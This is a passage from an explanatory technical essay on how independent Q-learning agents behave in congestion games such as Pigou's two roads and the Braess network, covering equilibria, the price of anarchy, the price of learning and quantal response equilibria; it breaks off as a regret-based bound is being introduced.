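# Independent Q-learners in congested networks: why optimising each agent's own reward can leave all of them worse off

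## Q-learning, congestion and the cost an agent does not see

In independent Q-learning, many software agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, each from its own rewards alone. Roads and data links are difficult environments for this method because they slow down as traffic increases, so each agent's travel time depends on what all the others choose. Even if every agent learns a good response to the traffic it meets, traffic as a whole can still move more slowly than necessary.

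The problem matters to engineers who might let learning software make routing decisions. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) gives the examples of internet routers that choose paths for packets and driverless cars that choose roads for commuters, both without central control. Transport researchers also use Q-learning as a rough model of people who settle on a route to work by trial and error, as in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026).

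### One learner in a fixed world

An agent, here a vehicle, a router or a simulated commuter, repeatedly chooses among options and gets feedback on its choices. An action is one of those options, such as a route. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number it tries to maximise. Shorter trips are better, so in traffic the reward is the negative of the travel time, and a trip of 0.8 hours gives a reward of −0.8. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action.

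Q-learning keeps one number for each action, written Q(a), as an estimate of the reward that action a brings. After each trip the agent moves the estimate for the route it took part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent's estimate for a road is −0.50, and it takes the road and the trip takes 0.80, so r = −0.80. With α = 0.1 the new estimate is −0.50 + 0.1 × (−0.80 + 0.50) = −0.53. The estimates for roads it did not take do not change, so an agent can keep avoiding a road because of a few bad trips long ago.

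When α is between 0 and 1, the agent's estimate is a running average in which older trips count for less and less. With α = 1 the agent forgets everything except the last trip, and with α = 0 it learns nothing. Carissimo and colleagues read 1/α as roughly the number of updates an agent needs to catch up when the true travel time changes. For α = 0.1 that means ten updates, but about 35% of the original gap between the estimate and the true time remains after ten, and 12% after twenty.

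An agent that always took the road with the highest estimate might never find out that another road had improved. The usual remedy is ε-greedy choice. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the agent picks among all its actions with equal probability; otherwise it picks the action with the highest estimate. The random pick can also be the action with the highest estimate, so an agent with two roads and ε = 0.1 takes the road with the higher estimate 95% of the time.

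A driver who decides afresh at every junction needs more than this, since a turning that looks quick now may lead into a queue later. The general form of Q-learning, as Watkins and Dayan (1992) present it in *Q-Learning*, therefore keeps a separate estimate for each pair of a state s (the situation the agent is in, such as the junction) and an action a:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

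Here s′ is the state the agent reaches next, and the max term is the highest estimated value among the actions b available there. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward n steps away is worth γⁿ times as much as the same reward now. Without states and with γ set to 0, this update reduces to the simple rule.

Carissimo and colleagues use the simple rule, in which an agent chooses a whole route for each trip. Michailidis and colleagues also do without states but keep γ in the update, so their estimates are no longer travel times. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose every trip takes one unit of time ends up with an estimate near −10. In a fixed environment, the ranking of the routes does not change, because the extra term is the same for each of them.

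For a single agent there is a strong guarantee. Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge, with probability 1, to the true long-run values of the actions under the best possible policy. An agent with those values in hand only has to take the action with the highest one. The proof needs several conditions:

- The world is fixed. The average reward depends only on the state and the agent's action, and the odds of moving from one state to another do not change.
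- Rewards stay within some bound, and the agent tries every action in every state without end.
- The agent stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action.
- The learning rates for each entry shrink, but not too fast: their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

A rate of 1/n at the nth try roughly fits the pattern and illustrates the idea. The steps are large enough in total to overcome a bad start, and they become small enough for the noise to die away. A constant α breaks the last condition, so with noisy rewards the estimates keep fluctuating indefinitely, even in a fixed environment. Engineers often accept this because a learner with α near zero cannot keep up with a changing environment. The theorem also does not cover how long convergence takes.

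### Many learners at once

When a hundred such agents share the same roads, each can be an independent learner, which learns only from its own rewards and treats all other agents as part of its environment. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) contrasted this with a joint-action learner, which observes what the others do and learns a value for every combination of actions. A hundred drivers choosing between two roads have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to store in a table, while an independent learner needs only two entries, one for each road.

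Observing other agents' actions may not help a learner much. Claus and Boutilier tested independent learners and joint-action learners, which observe those actions, on a small game in which two agents earn 10 if their choices match and nothing if they do not. The joint-action learners coordinated only a little sooner.

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, argue that independent learning is practical because it needs no communication or synchronisation, which can be difficult or impossible when bandwidth is limited, delays matter or data are private. They also point out that the value of one agent's policy depends on the policies of the others. An agent's best policy therefore depends on what the others are doing, so some notion of equilibrium has to replace optimality.

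The single-agent guarantee also fails, because it requires a fixed world. On a road that slows down with use, the average reward for taking it depends on how many others take it, and that number shifts as they learn. Watkins and Dayan's proof treats each past episode as a card in a deck, and shows that the agent's current estimates are exactly the values it would get from an imaginary game of replaying those cards. The game comes to resemble the real world because every card is a fair sample of that world. When the other agents are learning, the old cards record traffic conditions that no longer hold, so this argument no longer applies.

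This change in an agent's environment, caused by the other agents' learning, is called non-stationarity. Claus and Boutilier concluded that it removes the guarantee of convergence. Q-learning can still work if every agent's behaviour eventually settles, as it did in the simple cooperative games they studied.

### Pigou's two roads

In a congestion game, the cost of a route or resource depends only on how many agents use it. The standard first example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described two roads between the same two places. Pigou wrote that traffic, left to itself, spreads until driving a cart is equally troublesome on both roads. He argued that moving a few carts from one road to the other might greatly ease the first while hardly burdening the second, and that a well-chosen tax could bring this about.

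*Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) traces the history of Pigou's two-road example. Pigou gave no numbers and meant it to illustrate a claim about industries with diminishing returns, not a theory of traffic. He dropped it from the book's second edition, after the economist Frank Knight had objected that a private owner of the crowded road would charge an efficient price without any tax. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s to explain traffic congestion, which is how it is used now.

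*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) works through the modern version with numbers. The wide road costs 1 however many drivers use it, and the narrow road costs x, the fraction of all drivers on it.

If everyone takes the narrow road, each driver's cost is 1. No driver gains by switching, since the cost on the wide road is also 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Traffic researchers call it a user equilibrium. If the drivers split evenly, half have a cost of 1 and half have a cost of 0.5, so the average is 0.75. In general the average is (1 − x) × 1 + x × x, or 1 − x + x², which is lowest at x = 1/2. The even split is therefore the social optimum (system optimum in traffic research), the set of choices with the lowest total cost over all agents. Selfish drivers will not keep to this split, because anyone on the wide road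 can nearly halve their cost by switching.

Moving from the equilibrium to the even split shortens the trip for half the drivers and leaves it unchanged for the other half. On the Braess network, a slightly larger example, every driver's trip takes longer at equilibrium than at the optimum.

The source of the loss is easiest to see with 100 drivers, each of whom adds 0.01 to the cost of the narrow road for everyone on it. Suppose 60 are already there. One more driver would pay 0.61 instead of 1, a saving of 0.39, and so switches. But the switch also costs the 60 others 0.01 each, 0.60 in all, so the total goes up by 0.21. That 0.60 is an externality, a cost that an agent's choice puts on others and that its own reward leaves out. The same sum at other points:

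| Drivers already on the narrow road | Average cost for all 100 | What the next driver saves by joining | What joining costs the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

From the fifty-first driver on, each arrival does more harm than good, and each has a reason to come until the very last, for whom the two roads are equal. (With a finite number of drivers, 99 on the narrow road and one on the wide road is an equilibrium too. Textbook figures assume a crowd so large that one driver makes no difference, and small simulations can miss them by a percent or so.)

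Q-learning cannot correct this. A driver who incurs a cost of 0.61 moves an estimate towards −0.61, and more training will never make that estimate include the 0.60 the driver adds to other drivers' costs. Suppose that all 100 drivers have come to prefer the narrow road and explore with ε = 0.1. At any moment about five of them are on the wide road, so the cost of the narrow road is about 0.95. Drivers who try the wide road incur a cost of 1. The drivers' estimates are accurate and their preference is correct given what the others do, yet the average cost stays near 0.95 when 0.75 is possible.

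### Bad equilibrium or bad learning

On Pigou's roads, then, the problem is entirely due to the incentives. Better learning would not help and might even hurt slightly, because drivers who stopped exploring would have a travel time of 1 instead of 0.95.

Learning can also lead to a poor outcome when the agents' incentives are aligned. Claus and Boutilier describe a game in which two agents always receive the same reward. Each has three actions. If both choose the first, or both choose the third, each receives 10. If both choose the second, each receives 2. If one chooses the first and the other the third, each receives a penalty, say −100. All other combinations give 0. Early on, while the partner still chooses more or less at random, the first and third actions each give (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 on average, while the second gives about 0.67. Both agents therefore learn to prefer the second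 action, and once both play it, neither gains by changing alone. Their early experience leaves them in an equilibrium that gives 2, although neither would have a reason to leave one that gives 10.

Carissimo and colleagues found that Q-learners in games of the Braess type either converge to the Nash equilibrium or cycle endlessly, jumping towards the social optimum and gradually sliding back. Some of those cycles gave the agents lower average costs than the equilibrium would have, so selfish learners that fail to converge can do better than equilibrium theory predicts.

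An operator who knows only that average travel time is 20% above the best possible cannot tell which cause is responsible, or whether both are. Michailidis and colleagues therefore distinguish the price of anarchy, which measures the equilibrium, from the price of learning, which measures the agents' current behaviour. The remedy depends on the cause. More training will not make Pigou's drivers split between the two roads, and a toll for harm done to others is the wrong remedy for two agents whose rewards are already identical.

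By the end, a reader should be able to compute the benchmarks for a network, predict where independent learners will settle on it, and test that prediction by experiment. If the result is bad, the reader should be able to tell whether the incentives or the learning caused it, judge how far it applies to a city or a real road, and choose a remedy that fits the cause.

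## Computing the benchmarks before training

Anyone who knows how the delay on each road or link grows with use can compute the three benchmarks needed to judge a trained population before training begins: the delay one agent faces when it makes its best reply while the others keep their routes, the delay at a Nash equilibrium, and the delay at the social optimum. On the network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, each takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

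### The Braess network

Traffic goes from a start to a destination by way of an upper or a lower junction. The upper route begins on a narrow road, which costs x, the fraction of all agents on it, and continues on a wide road, which always costs 1. The lower route has the wide road first and a second narrow road after it. A free link leads from the upper junction to the lower one, so an agent can also take the first narrow road, cross over and take the second. Carissimo and colleagues, who trained their Q-learners on this network, label the three routes up, down and cross. With n agents in all, of whom U go up, D go down and C cross, the costs are:

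| Route | Cost to each agent on it |
|---|---|
| up | 1 + (U + C)/n |
| down | 1 + (D + C)/n |
| cross | (U + 2C + D)/n |

Because U + D + C = n, the travel time for crossing is 1 + C/n. Going up takes U/n longer than crossing, and going down takes D/n longer, so crossing is never slower, whatever the other agents do.

If a fraction c of the agents cross and the rest split evenly between up and down, crossing costs 1 + c and each of the other routes costs 1.5 + c/2. The average cost per agent is c(1 + c) + (1 − c)(1.5 + c/2) = 1.5 + c²/2.

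| Fraction crossing | Cost of crossing | Cost of up or down | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The average travel time is lowest when nobody crosses and the agents split evenly between up and down. This is the social optimum, with a travel time of 1.5 each. In every row of the table except the last, agents on the outer routes can save time by crossing, so the equilibrium has everyone crossing, with a travel time of 2 each.

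If the city closes the zero-delay link, only the up and down routes remain, traffic splits evenly between them, and every trip takes 1.5 again. Opening the link makes every trip a third longer, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

### One agent's best reply

At the optimal split of 100 agents, 50 take the upper route and 50 take the lower, and each has a travel time of 1.5. Suppose 99 of them keep their routes and one agent from the upper route learns. If it crosses, it is one of 50 agents on the first narrow road and one of 51 on the second, so its travel time is 0.50 + 0.51 = 1.01. Because the other agents never change, the learner's environment is fixed, as Watkins and Dayan's guarantee requires, and a Q-learner will reliably find the crossing route.

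A developer who ran this test would see a saving of almost a third. The operator would see almost no change, because the cost to each of the 50 agents on the lower route rises by only 0.01 and the total cost rises from 150 to 150.01. But if the developer then installs the same policy in all 100 agents, the cost to each agent is 2.

The policy is still correct in the narrow sense that no agent can do better by leaving it, but the conditions it responds to have changed. One agent could achieve 1.01 only because 99 others stayed off the link, so 1.01 makes no sense as a target for a population, whose average can never fall below 1.5.

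On a larger network, finding an agent's best reply is a shortest-path problem. The engineer removes the agent, adds one to the remaining load on each link, and finds the lowest-cost route at those loads. A population is at a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent can lower its cost by switching to the route found this way, so comparing that route with each agent's present one is also the most direct test of equilibrium.

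In the Braess network with 100 agents, the test finds other equilibria close to the textbook one. When U agents take the upper route, each can save (U − 1)/100 by switching to the crossing route, so an agent alone on the upper route gains nothing by switching. One agent on the upper route, one on the lower and 98 crossing is also an equilibrium, with an average of 1.98. Carissimo and colleagues call the outcome with everyone crossing the unique equilibrium, but strictly it is unique only when the number of agents is very large.

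Traffic researchers usually assume such a crowd. Their standard solution is the Wardrop equilibrium, which John Glen Wardrop described in a 1952 paper. At this equilibrium, all the routes in use between two places take the same time, and no unused route is faster. Macault, Scarsini and Tomala (2020), in *Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games*, note that the equilibrium load on each link is unique if every link's travel time strictly increases with its load.

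The Wardrop equilibrium is easier to compute than the equilibria of a finite game, and it is usually a good approximation to them for large populations. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves that the finite equilibria approach it as the number of agents grows and each one's share of the traffic shrinks. The number of agents required may be very large, so *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) advises care in using the approximation. With ten agents on the Braess network, there is an equilibrium in which one takes the upper route, one takes the lower route and eight take the crossing route. Its average travel time is 1.82, 9% below the Wardrop figure, so a small simulation needs benchmarks computed for its own number of agents.

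### What selfish switching minimises

The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that selfish switching always stops in a congestion game, provided that agents move one at a time and only when they gain. This is not obvious, because each agent that moves to a quicker route slows down the agents already there, who may then want to move themselves, so it might seem that the switching could go round in circles.

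His argument attaches a number to every arrangement of the agents. For each link, imagine the agents arriving one after another, and write down what the link costs at each arrival. Rosenthal's potential, Φ, is the sum of all these entries over all links e:

Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ)]

Here nₑ is the number of agents on link e, and cₑ(k) is each agent's cost on the link when k agents are on it. An agent that leaves link e removes cₑ(nₑ) from Φ, which was its cost there, and an agent that joins adds cₑ(nₑ + 1), which will be its cost there. So when one agent moves, Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's own cost. Every move that lowers the agent's cost therefore lowers Φ, and because the number of arrangements is finite, such moves must eventually end. At that point no agent can lower its cost by moving alone, so the agents are at a Nash equilibrium.

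On the Braess network with 100 agents, the potential and the total cost move in opposite directions:

| Up / down / cross | Potential Φ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 125.50 | 150.00 |
| 49 / 50 / 1 | 125.01 | 150.01 |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 107.00 | 162.50 |
| 1 / 1 / 98 | 101.00 | 198.02 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 101.00 | 200.00 |

The first switch lowers Φ by 0.49, the amount the switching agent saves. The agents then keep lowering Φ until it reaches 101, while total cost rises by a third.

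The potential is lower than the total cost because it counts each agent at the cost it met on arrival and omits the externality, which is the cost that later arrivals add. When all 100 agents take a narrow road, the costs on arrival range from 0.01 to 1.00 and sum to 50.5. Each agent's actual cost is 1.00, so the total is 100.

For a very large crowd the sum turns into an integral, and both benchmarks become standard optimisation problems. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, set them side by side, building on work from the 1950s. With x for the load on a link and c(x) for its cost:

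- A Wardrop equilibrium minimises the sum over all links of ∫₀ˣ c(t) dt.
- The social optimum minimises the sum over all links of x · c(x).

The first problem is convex if costs never fall as load rises, and the second is convex for most cost curves in use, so ordinary software can solve both. An engineer with only an equilibrium solver can also find the optimum by adding to each link's cost its marginal cost, x · c′(x), and solving for the equilibrium under these adjusted costs. The marginal cost is the extra delay that one more unit of traffic causes for the others on that link. (Many authors use "marginal cost" for the whole adjusted cost.) Tolls are based on the same calculation. On the Braess network, a narrow road's adjusted cost is 2x. At the even split, all three routes have an adjusted cost of 2, and if anyone crossed, the crossing route would have the highest adjusted cost.

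Computing the benchmarks for a small game doesn't require a solver. If the agents are interchangeable, a hundred of them can divide among three routes in only 5,151 ways, and a short program can calculate the total reward for each division and check whether any agent would gain by switching routes.

The two problems have the same answer when every link's travel time is proportional to its load, with no fixed part. Total travel time is then exactly twice the potential, so selfish agents who minimise the potential also minimise total travel time. In networks with linear travel times, the gap between the two answers therefore comes from links that combine fixed and load-dependent delay in different proportions.

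### How bad an equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy is the average travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the average travel time at the optimum. It is 4/3 on both the Braess network (2/1.5) and Pigou's two roads (1/0.75). Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any network, with any number of origins and destinations, if each agent is a negligible share of the traffic and the travel time on each link is ax + b, where x is the traffic on that link and a and b are not negative.

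The potential alone gives a looser bound of 2. A linear link contributes ax²/2 + bx to the potential and ax² + bx to the total cost, so the potential is between half the total cost and all of it. The equilibrium's total cost is therefore at most twice its potential. The equilibrium minimises the potential, so its potential is at most the optimum's potential, which is at most the optimum's total cost. Hence the equilibrium's total cost is at most twice the optimum's.

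To sharpen 2 to 4/3, Roughgarden and Tardos build up the full traffic in two halves:

1. Halve the equilibrium traffic on every link. At load x/2 the adjusted cost of a link is 2a(x/2) + b = ax + b, which is its ordinary cost at the full equilibrium. The routes in use therefore tie on adjusted cost and no other route beats them, which makes this the cheapest way to carry half the traffic.
2. The halved traffic costs at least a quarter of what the equilibrium costs, because ax²/4 + bx/2 is at least a quarter of ax² + bx.
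3. Any routing of the full traffic has to carry the other half too. Each extra unit raises total cost by at least the adjusted cost of its cheapest route, which equals the equilibrium travel time. Half the traffic at that rate comes to half the equilibrium cost.

Every routing, including the optimum, therefore has a total travel time at least three quarters of the equilibrium's. On the Braess network, the first half of the traffic adds 0.5 to the total and the second half adds at least 1, so the lower bound is 1.5, which is exactly the optimum. The theorem also limits Braess's paradox, because when travel times are linear in traffic and there is a single origin and destination, closing roads can't shorten the equilibrium trip by more than a quarter.

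Steeper cost curves allow larger losses. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roghgarden, 2002) gives exact upper bounds on the price of anarchy of 1.63 for quadratic costs and 1.90 for cubic ones. For polynomials of degree p, the bound is 1/(1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)), which grows roughly like p/ln p. The travel-time curve that traffic engineers most often use rises with the fourth power of the load, for which the bound is 2.15. Two parallel roads, one with a constant cost and one with a cost of xᵖ, reach these bounds, so a more complicated network does not raise them.

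If costs can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost has no upper bound. As p grows, the optimal cost on those two roads tends to zero while the equilibrium cost stays at 1. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) incorrectly gives an upper bound of 2 for any increasing costs. For the general case, Roughgarden and Tardos proved instead that selfish traffic costs no more than an optimal routing of twice as much traffic.

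The delay on a data link rises sharply as the link fills. In a simple queueing model, a link with capacity u and traffic x has a delay of 1/(u − x), and Roughgarden's ceiling depends on how close total traffic comes to the capacity of the smallest link. The ceiling is 1.21 when total traffic is 50% of that capacity, 2.08 at 90%, and 5.5 at 99%.

The upper bound on the price of anarchy is higher when a single agent can noticeably affect costs. *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) gives a bound of 5/2 for linear costs and finitely many agents.

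All of these are worst cases over whole classes of networks, and a given network may do far better. Michailidis and colleagues computed the equilibrium and the optimum before training. Their two-source version of the Braess network has an equilibrium total of 400 and an optimal total of 300, a ratio of 1.33. In their simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, the two totals are equal at all three stages of its expansion (9,700, 7,349 and 6,648), so the price of anarchy is 1 at each stage. If they had known only that a cost curve was quadratic, they could have concluded only that the ratio was at most 1.63.

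### Separating bad incentives from bad learning

The price of anarchy describes agents who have finished adjusting. For agents that are still learning, Michailidis and colleagues define the price of learning at time t as the expected total cost of the agents' current policies divided by the total cost at the social optimum. It is always at least 1 but can be above or below the price of anarchy.

Dividing one by the other splits the loss into two factors:

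price of learning = price of anarchy × (current cost ÷ cost at the worst equilibrium)

If a network has a price of anarchy of 1.2 and its agents run at 1.5 times the optimal cost, the second factor is 1.25, meaning the agents' cost is 25% above the equilibrium cost. Settling into equilibrium would remove that excess, but the cost would still be 20% above the optimum, however well the agents learned.

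*D3C* (2020) describes agents on a variant of the Braess network that learn by gradient descent, adjusting their choices in small steps to reduce cost. Their final cost is 80/65, or 1.23, times the optimum, which is exactly the equilibrium ratio. The learning has therefore worked, and the incentives account for the entire loss.

*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) gives the opposite case. Its simplest network has two identical roads whose travel time is proportional to load, so an even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, and the price of anarchy is 1. After each round, the agents see the travel times on both roads and shift their probabilities towards the faster one with a fixed step size, which is a different rule from Q-learning. They all react to the same information at once, so a large enough population overshoots, and soon almost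 everyone takes one road in one round and the other road in the next. Rosenthal's argument doesn't apply, because it requires agents to move one at a time. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for any fixed step size, however small, a large enough population will drive the long-run average travel time towards twice the optimum. Each road still carries half the traffic on average over time, so an operator who looked only at average loads would think the system was in equilibrium.

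The Braess network cannot show this kind of failure. No route ever has a travel time above 2, which is already the travel time at equilibrium, so learners cannot do worse than the equilibrium.

The price of learning should not be read alone, because it can take the same value at an equilibrium and far from one. If all 100 agents go up, each has a cost of 2 and the price of learning is 4/3, the same as the price of anarchy. This is nowhere near an equilibrium, since any one agent could cut its cost to 1.01 by changing route. The best-reply saving is 0.99 in this case and zero at the equilibrium where everyone crosses.

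Exploration also changes the price of learning. Suppose every agent has come to prefer crossing but picks a route at random with probability ε = 0.1. About 93% then cross at any moment, the average cost is about 1.94, and the price of learning is 1.29 instead of 1.33. The ratio is lower because a few agents take the outer routes by chance, not because the agents have learned to cooperate. It therefore helps to compute the ratio both for the agents' actual behaviour and for their preferred actions alone. Learners can also cycle, so both figures should be averaged over a long stretch of rounds.

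Small gaps between the two prices deserve little weight even after that correction. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) study the case where the cost of every agent's route is at most 1 + δ times the lowest available. With polynomial costs of degree d and a small δ, total cost can differ from the equilibrium cost by a fraction of up to about √(dδ), in either direction. For linear costs and δ = 0.01, that is about 10%. In their example, drivers cross ten copies of Pigou's network in a row, and each driver takes the wide road in exactly one of them. Every driver's route is then about 1% slower than the fastest, yet everyone's trip is 9% shorter than at equilibrium.

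Learners with noisy estimates can easily miss a 1% difference, so agents may be effectively at equilibrium even when their population's cost is 5% below the equilibrium cost.

How much allowance to make depends on the network's shape. In a network made only of parts joined end to end or side by side, with no link like the Braess crossing, Cheng and Jiang's limits are much tighter. Total cost can then exceed the equilibrium cost by at most δ, and can fall below it by about hδ, where h is the largest number of links on any route.

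### More than one equilibrium

In a very large crowd all equilibria of a given network have the same total cost, so the comparison has a single reference point. Finite populations can have equilibria of different quality. Chotibut and colleagues give a small example with two agents and two roads, each of which costs as much as the number of agents on it. If the agents take different roads, each pays 1. If both toss a coin, each pays 1.5 on average, and neither can gain by changing alone, so that is an equilibrium too. The price of anarchy, which always refers to the worst equilibrium, is 1.5. (With N agents it shrinks to 1 + 1/N.)

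The companion to the price of anarchy is the price of stability, the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimum. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, showed that for finite games with linear costs it is at most 1.6, whereas the worst equilibrium can reach 5/2. If the price of learning is above the price of anarchy, the agents have done worse than every equilibrium, and the excess is due to learning. If it is below the price of stability, they have done better than every equilibrium. If it is between the two, incentives explain the loss only up to the price of stability. The rest depends on which outcome the agents have learned, as in Claus and Boutilier's game, where both partners settled into the worse equilibrium. The best-reply test then shows whether the agents have settled at all.

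For a network too large to enumerate, an engineer can start from many random arrangements, let agents switch one at a time until none can gain by switching, and record the total cost at each stopping point. The highest cost found is only a lower bound on the cost of the worst equilibrium, because the search may miss a bad equilibrium that few starting points lead to.

Missing the worst equilibrium may not matter much in practice. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) includes a game whose worst equilibrium is so brittle that gradient descent from a random start would almost surely reach the best one instead. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove more generally that in finite games with the highest price of anarchy possible for their class, every agent is indifferent between its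 route at the worst equilibrium and its route at the optimum, so no agent would lose by switching alone. The price of anarchy therefore predicts outcomes less well for learners that explore than for agents that stay put when indifferent.

This kind of fragility does not guarantee an escape, though. When everyone on the Braess network crosses, all three routes cost 2, so every agent is indifferent among them. But once two agents are on the upper route, each can save 0.01 by going back to crossing, and with fifty on that route, each can save 0.49.

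## Predicting where independent learners will settle

An engineer can compute an equilibrium without knowing how the agents learn, but where the agents end up also depends on how they explore, how large their steps are and which estimates they update. Theorists have results for several kinds of learner, but most cover simplified algorithms related to Q-learning, so whether a result applies to a given system depends on its conditions.

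### Softmax learners and quantal response equilibrium

Under ε-greedy choice, an agent's behaviour jumps when one road's estimate overtakes the other's. With ε = 0.1, the agent goes from taking that road 5% of the time to taking it 95% of the time. Such jumps are hard to analyse, so much of the theory assumes softmax (or Boltzmann) choice, in which the agent picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). The temperature T sets how much the agent explores. If one road's estimate is higher by 0.1, an agent with T = 0.1 takes that road 73% of the time, and an agent with T = 0.01 takes it almost always. T has the same unit as the reward, so if the reward changes from hours to minutes, T has to be multiplied by 60 to keep the choice probabilities the same.

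Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse a continuous-time version called smooth Q-learning. Write xᵢ for the probability that an agent picks action i, uᵢ for the average reward of that action given what the others are doing, and ū for the agent's average reward over all its choices. Up to the choice of time unit, the probabilities change at the rate

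dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(uᵢ − ū) − T (ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)]

The uᵢ − ū term raises the probability of actions that do better than the agent's own average. The exploration term, which contains T, is positive for actions the agent rarely picks, because their ln xᵢ is far below the average of the logarithms. It pushes the probability of these actions back up, so no action ever dies out completely.

The agent's behaviour stops changing when the square bracket is zero for every action. Then uᵢ − T ln xᵢ has the same value for all of them, and solving for the probabilities gives

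xᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

When this holds for every agent at once, the population is at a quantal response equilibrium. Each agent then uses every action, choosing those with higher rewards more often, whereas at a Nash equilibrium it uses only actions that have the highest reward. As T approaches zero, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

On Pigou's two roads the narrow road gives a reward of −x and the wide road −1, so the condition becomes x/(1 − x) = exp((1 − x)/T). It has one solution for each T, which a few rounds of trial and error will find:

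| Temperature T | Share on the narrow road | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0.75 |

At T = 0.1, every driver takes the narrow road on 84% of trips, at a cost of 0.84, and the wide road on the rest, at a cost of 1. The population stays at this split, although any driver who always took the narrow road would save 0.16 on each of those wide-road trips, or about 0.03 per trip overall. Exploration lowers the average cost here only because it moves drivers towards an even split, which happens to be the social optimum. If the wide road cost 10, the social optimum would be for everyone to take the narrow road, and exploration would raise the average cost by sending some drivers onto the wide one.

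Leonardos and Piliouras proved that smooth Q-learning converges to a set of quantal response equilibria in every potential game, even when agents explore at different rates. Every congestion game has Rosenthal's potential, so the theorem covers any road network. The proof adapts Rosenthal's idea by showing that the potential minus T times the entropy of each agent's choices falls as the agents learn. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. For a large crowd on Pigou's roads, the falling quantity is x²/2 + (1 − x) − T·H(x), where H is the entropy. Setting its slope to zero gives the condition above.

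In a large crowd with ordinary delay curves, the temperature moves this resting point smoothly. In a small population, it can also determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the two-agent example from Chotibut and colleagues, the delay on each of two roads equals the number of agents on it. When T is above 0.5, the only quantal response equilibrium is for each agent to choose a road by coin toss. Below 0.5, that equilibrium is unstable and the agents come to favour different roads. At T = 0.25, each keeps to its own road about 98% of the time, and its average delay is 1.04 instead of 1.5. Leonardos and Piliouras showed that a temporary phase of heavy exploration can multiply every agent's long-run reward by an arbitrarily large factor in some potential games and divide it by an arbitrarily large factor in others.

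### What the smooth equation leaves out

The theorem applies to infinitely small steps and average rewards. It also assumes that an agent updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, but a Q-learner updates only the action it has just taken.

*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows that the smooth equation describes two variants of Q-learning. One takes larger steps for rarely used actions to make up for updating them less often, and the other holds each agent's policy fixed for thousands of rounds before updating anything. Under plain Q-learning, the agents' behaviour has the same resting point but may never settle there.

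They tested this on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two agents either cooperates or defects. An agent always gets a higher reward by defecting, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. With α = 0.01 and T = 1, the smooth equation predicts that within a few hundred steps each agent will cooperate 23% of the time. Plain Q-learners with a discount factor of γ = 0 settled near that point. With γ = 0.8, one pair seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation for about two million steps, then fell into oscillations that never stopped. At this temperature the resting point becomes unstable when γ exceeds about 0.75. The long cooperative phase did not occur when the starting estimates were high.

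Agents that choose one whole route per trip have no later state to plan for, so a developer can set their discount factor, γ, to zero without losing anything. This removes the instability that comes from a high γ. Because of that instability, a run that stays flat for a hundred thousand steps is weak evidence that agents with a high γ have converged.

### Regret, and bounds that need no convergence

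Some guarantees hold even if behaviour never settles. An agent's regret is its total delay so far minus the delay it would have had by taking the best single route throughout, with the other agents' choices unchanged. A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below, whatever the others do.

If all the agents are no-regret learners, the price-of-anarchy bound applies to their average cost. For a large crowd and link costs of the form ax + b, the proof takes four steps:

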